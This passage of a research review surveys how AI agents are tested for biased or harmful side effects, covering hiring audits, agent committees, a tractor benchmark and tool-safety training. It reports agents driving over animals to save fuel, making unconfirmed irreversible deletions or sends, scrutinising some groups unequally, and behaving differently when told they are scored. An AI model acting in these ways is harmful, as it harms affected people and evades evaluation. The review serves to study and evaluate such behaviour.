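Small differences in scores can still affect decisions. In one of the four combinations, the model advanced 50% of applicants with white-male-coded names and 64.6% of those with black-female-coded names. The ratio of these rates, 0.77, is below the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign. None of the other 33 combinations fell below it, so this could easily be a chance result. The audit could also have missed moderate biases. With 24 hiring profiles and two runs each, it had a 66% chance of detecting a shift of half a noise standard deviation against one group.

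A larger study suggests that the direction of bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment at large American companies had found a 1.6-point gap in the same direction. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one favouring Black-coded names, by as much as 3.01 points. The gender gap also reversed, from 1.92 points in favour of men to as much as 5.80 in favour of women.

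Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage, but they don't test this, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. Whatever the cause, an audit of one model is weak evidence about its successor, and a correction designed for the 2023 bias could make a newer model's bias worse.

Both studies test single decisions. Morla and colleagues vary how much a model deliberates, and in one condition let it ask for more information, but each condition uses a single model call and runs no tools. Differences could grow over a sequence of decisions. If applicants had to pass three independent screens as uneven as the worst one above, 27% of those with black-female-coded names would get through, compared with 12.5% of those with white-male-coded names. A later decision could also correct an earlier one, and tests of single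 calls can't show which happens.

### Looking inside the decision

In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed a hiring decision through several stages. Three agents screened each candidate, and three more made the final choice. The agents recorded private assessments, public arguments, scores, votes and any points they flagged for investigation. The researchers collected more than 311,000 records from committees built on three models.

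Hiring rates often differed little between groups even when the agents had treated candidates unequally before the decision. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agents privately raised concerns about career gaps for 94% of candidates who had one and 32% of those who didn't, but hired the two groups at similar rates. A single agent wanted further investigation of Black and White British candidates at nearly the same rate, but in a committee the rates were 35.7% and 30.5%, respectively.

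The researchers then gave the agents specific instructions, such as not to treat a career gap as a risk without job-related evidence. This reduced their combined measure of unfairness by 72.3%, while the share of candidates hired fell only from 92.5% to 90.7%. A general reminder to avoid bias slightly increased the unfairness measure.

Those high hiring rates also call for caution, because outcomes can't differ much when a committee hires nearly everyone. Some of the scrutiny may be reasonable, since an employer can fairly ask about a career gap. The agents also only said what they would investigate. Nobody carried out the investigations, so the study can't show whether the extra suspicion would have kept anyone from being hired.

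### What agents will pay to avoid harm

Tests for side effects are better at giving actions consequences. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each drove two simulated tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 more units. The instructions never mentioned animals. In the main version, they said the team would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without defining morality.

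GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 0.4% of encounters and GPT-4o mini in 98.8%. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor when hit, so confusion about the controls did not cause the deaths. When Brazilek and colleagues removed morality from the instructions, every model drove over animals in at least 84% of encounters.

The extra fuel an agent will use to avoid an animal is a rough measure of the weight it gives that animal, much like the penalty weight $\lambda$. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when going around took 1 extra unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. An agent with a single fixed weight would go around every animal until the extra fuel reached some threshold, and drove over every animal beyond it. About a fifth of the detours took no extra fuel, and some models still drove over animals in those cases, which no positive weight can explain.

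The rates also depend on the prompt. Removing four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, lowered Sonnet 5's rate from about 18% to 3%. A model's score on this test is therefore specific to its instructions and may not apply when the model is used for another job.

In HarvestBench, all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the models had no preference, all nine differences would go in the same direction only about 0.4% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models valued farm animals as property, although some of the wild species could also count as pests.

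Asking the models to act morally didn't significantly change how much corn they took from a neighbour's field, which is a more worrying result for fairness. The game stopped the tractor and offered a choice at every animal, but never at the neighbour's corn. Ten outages in one neighbourhood are more like the corn, because the operator gets no prompt as the burden builds up.

### Teaching agents what their tools do

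In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to use tools more safely and efficiently. In their simulated office, every tool has a label that shows whether it computes something, reads information, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. The model doesn't see these labels by default. The researchers use them to produce training examples and check what the model did.

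A program then replays the agent's actions and checks three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before doing anything irreversible, must not repeat an action if that would create a duplicate, and must read information before changing it. Before training, one small model made 94 unconfirmed deletions or sends on the main test. Training raised its task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop it had never seen. The safety habits transferred only partly to new tools, because the model had learned to link confirmation to particular tool names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

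The labels identify what a tool changes, such as a calendar event, but not whom the change affects. If a user confirms each cancellation, an agent that cancels ten meetings with one colleague is as safe under these rules as one that cancels a single meeting with each of ten colleagues.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, also check for irreversible effects outside the task. They run the same task in matched environments, with and without hazards such as a misleading message from one of the user's contacts. With four kinds of hazard present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Like the office simulation, their check records whether damage occurred but not how it was distributed among the people affected.

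### The closest tests over many steps

No existing test appears to measure how a language-model agent's side effects are distributed across social groups over many steps, though a few measure something similar. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had language models hand out work to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal shares. The 20 models scored between 0.415 and 0.637, and random allocation scored 0.817.

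These models clearly concentrated work on the most productive recipients. But sharing out work was the task itself, and the models saw an updated fairness score after every round. The recipients were anonymous smaller models, so the test had no social groups to compare. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency, which is meant to stop a model from scoring well on only one of them. Yet a simple rule that favoured the most efficient recipients outscored all 20 models with a fairness of only 0.25.

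*MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra et al., 2025) compares groups over time in simulations of lending, healthcare and education. It adds up each group's outcomes over a whole episode before calculating a rate, which matters when conditions change. If 1 of 10 patients in a region dies in a quiet month and 30 of 100 die during an epidemic, the overall death rate is 28%, but the average of the monthly rates is 20%. The simulations are for training agents by reinforcement learning with fairness already in the objective, so they don't test whether an agent would cause unfairness as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

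| Study | Actions have consequences | Agent can use earlier steps | Compares groups | Fairness is outside the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morla and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Only within the committee | Yes, for one candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Yes | Only through short messages | Farm and wild animals | Yes, though most runs mention morality |
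| Kovalenko and Redchych | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, only individuals | No |
| Lazri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*AgentDoG2* (2026) lists unfair allocation among 11 categories of real-world harm from agents on long tasks. It counts an allocation as unfair only if it violates an explicit fairness norm that applies to the case, so ten cuts to Riverside would count only if someone had already adopted a rule about sharing outages.

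### What a combined test would need

A combined test would use both comparisons. Let $Y_g$ be the total harm to group $g$ over a whole run. The agent's effect on that group is

$$E_g = \mathbb{E}[Y_g \text{ with the agent}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_g \text{ without the agent}]$$

and the gap between groups is $E_A - E_B$. The test should report each group's effect, because a total would hide the gap and the gap alone would hide levelling down.

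The researchers would then swap the groups and run the test again. The table adds a third operator, which always cuts power to group A wherever it lives:

| Operator | Cuts to A and B, with A in Riverside | Cuts to A and B, with A in Hilltop |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the cheapest option | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Targets group A | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Splits the cuts evenly | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

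The first two operators have the same record when group A lives in Riverside, and only the swap distinguishes them. They need different remedies. A limit on the gap would address the first operator's choices, but the second has to stop using group membership as a reason to cut.

A test for unfair effects would need to give the agent an ordinary task, such as keeping a power grid running cheaply, without hinting that anyone is checking how it distributes burdens. When Brazilek and colleagues told two models that the treatment of animals would affect their score, both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. The agent's actions would also have to affect what happens next, and the agent would need access to a record of its earlier choices. Otherwise the test couldn't distinguish an agent that ignores an unequal history from one that can't know about it.

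The simulation would have to track everyone the agent affects, including people the agent never deals with, like the villagers whose water pump depends on Hilltop's power. The labels that Kovalenko and Redchych attach to tools could be a starting point if the labels also listed the people who depend on each resource.

Decisions within a run influence one another, so researchers would need many runs. Brazilek and colleagues therefore treat a whole shift on the farm as one observation. For single decisions, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repetitions, or 108 calls per group, to detect a moderate bias reliably. The same number of ten-decision runs would take 1,080 calls per group.

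Records from real deployments can't easily replace the simulation, for the same reason that credit records couldn't in the lending research. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* adds that a bank may have less data about people it excluded in the past, so its estimates are least certain for the groups most likely to have been harmed.
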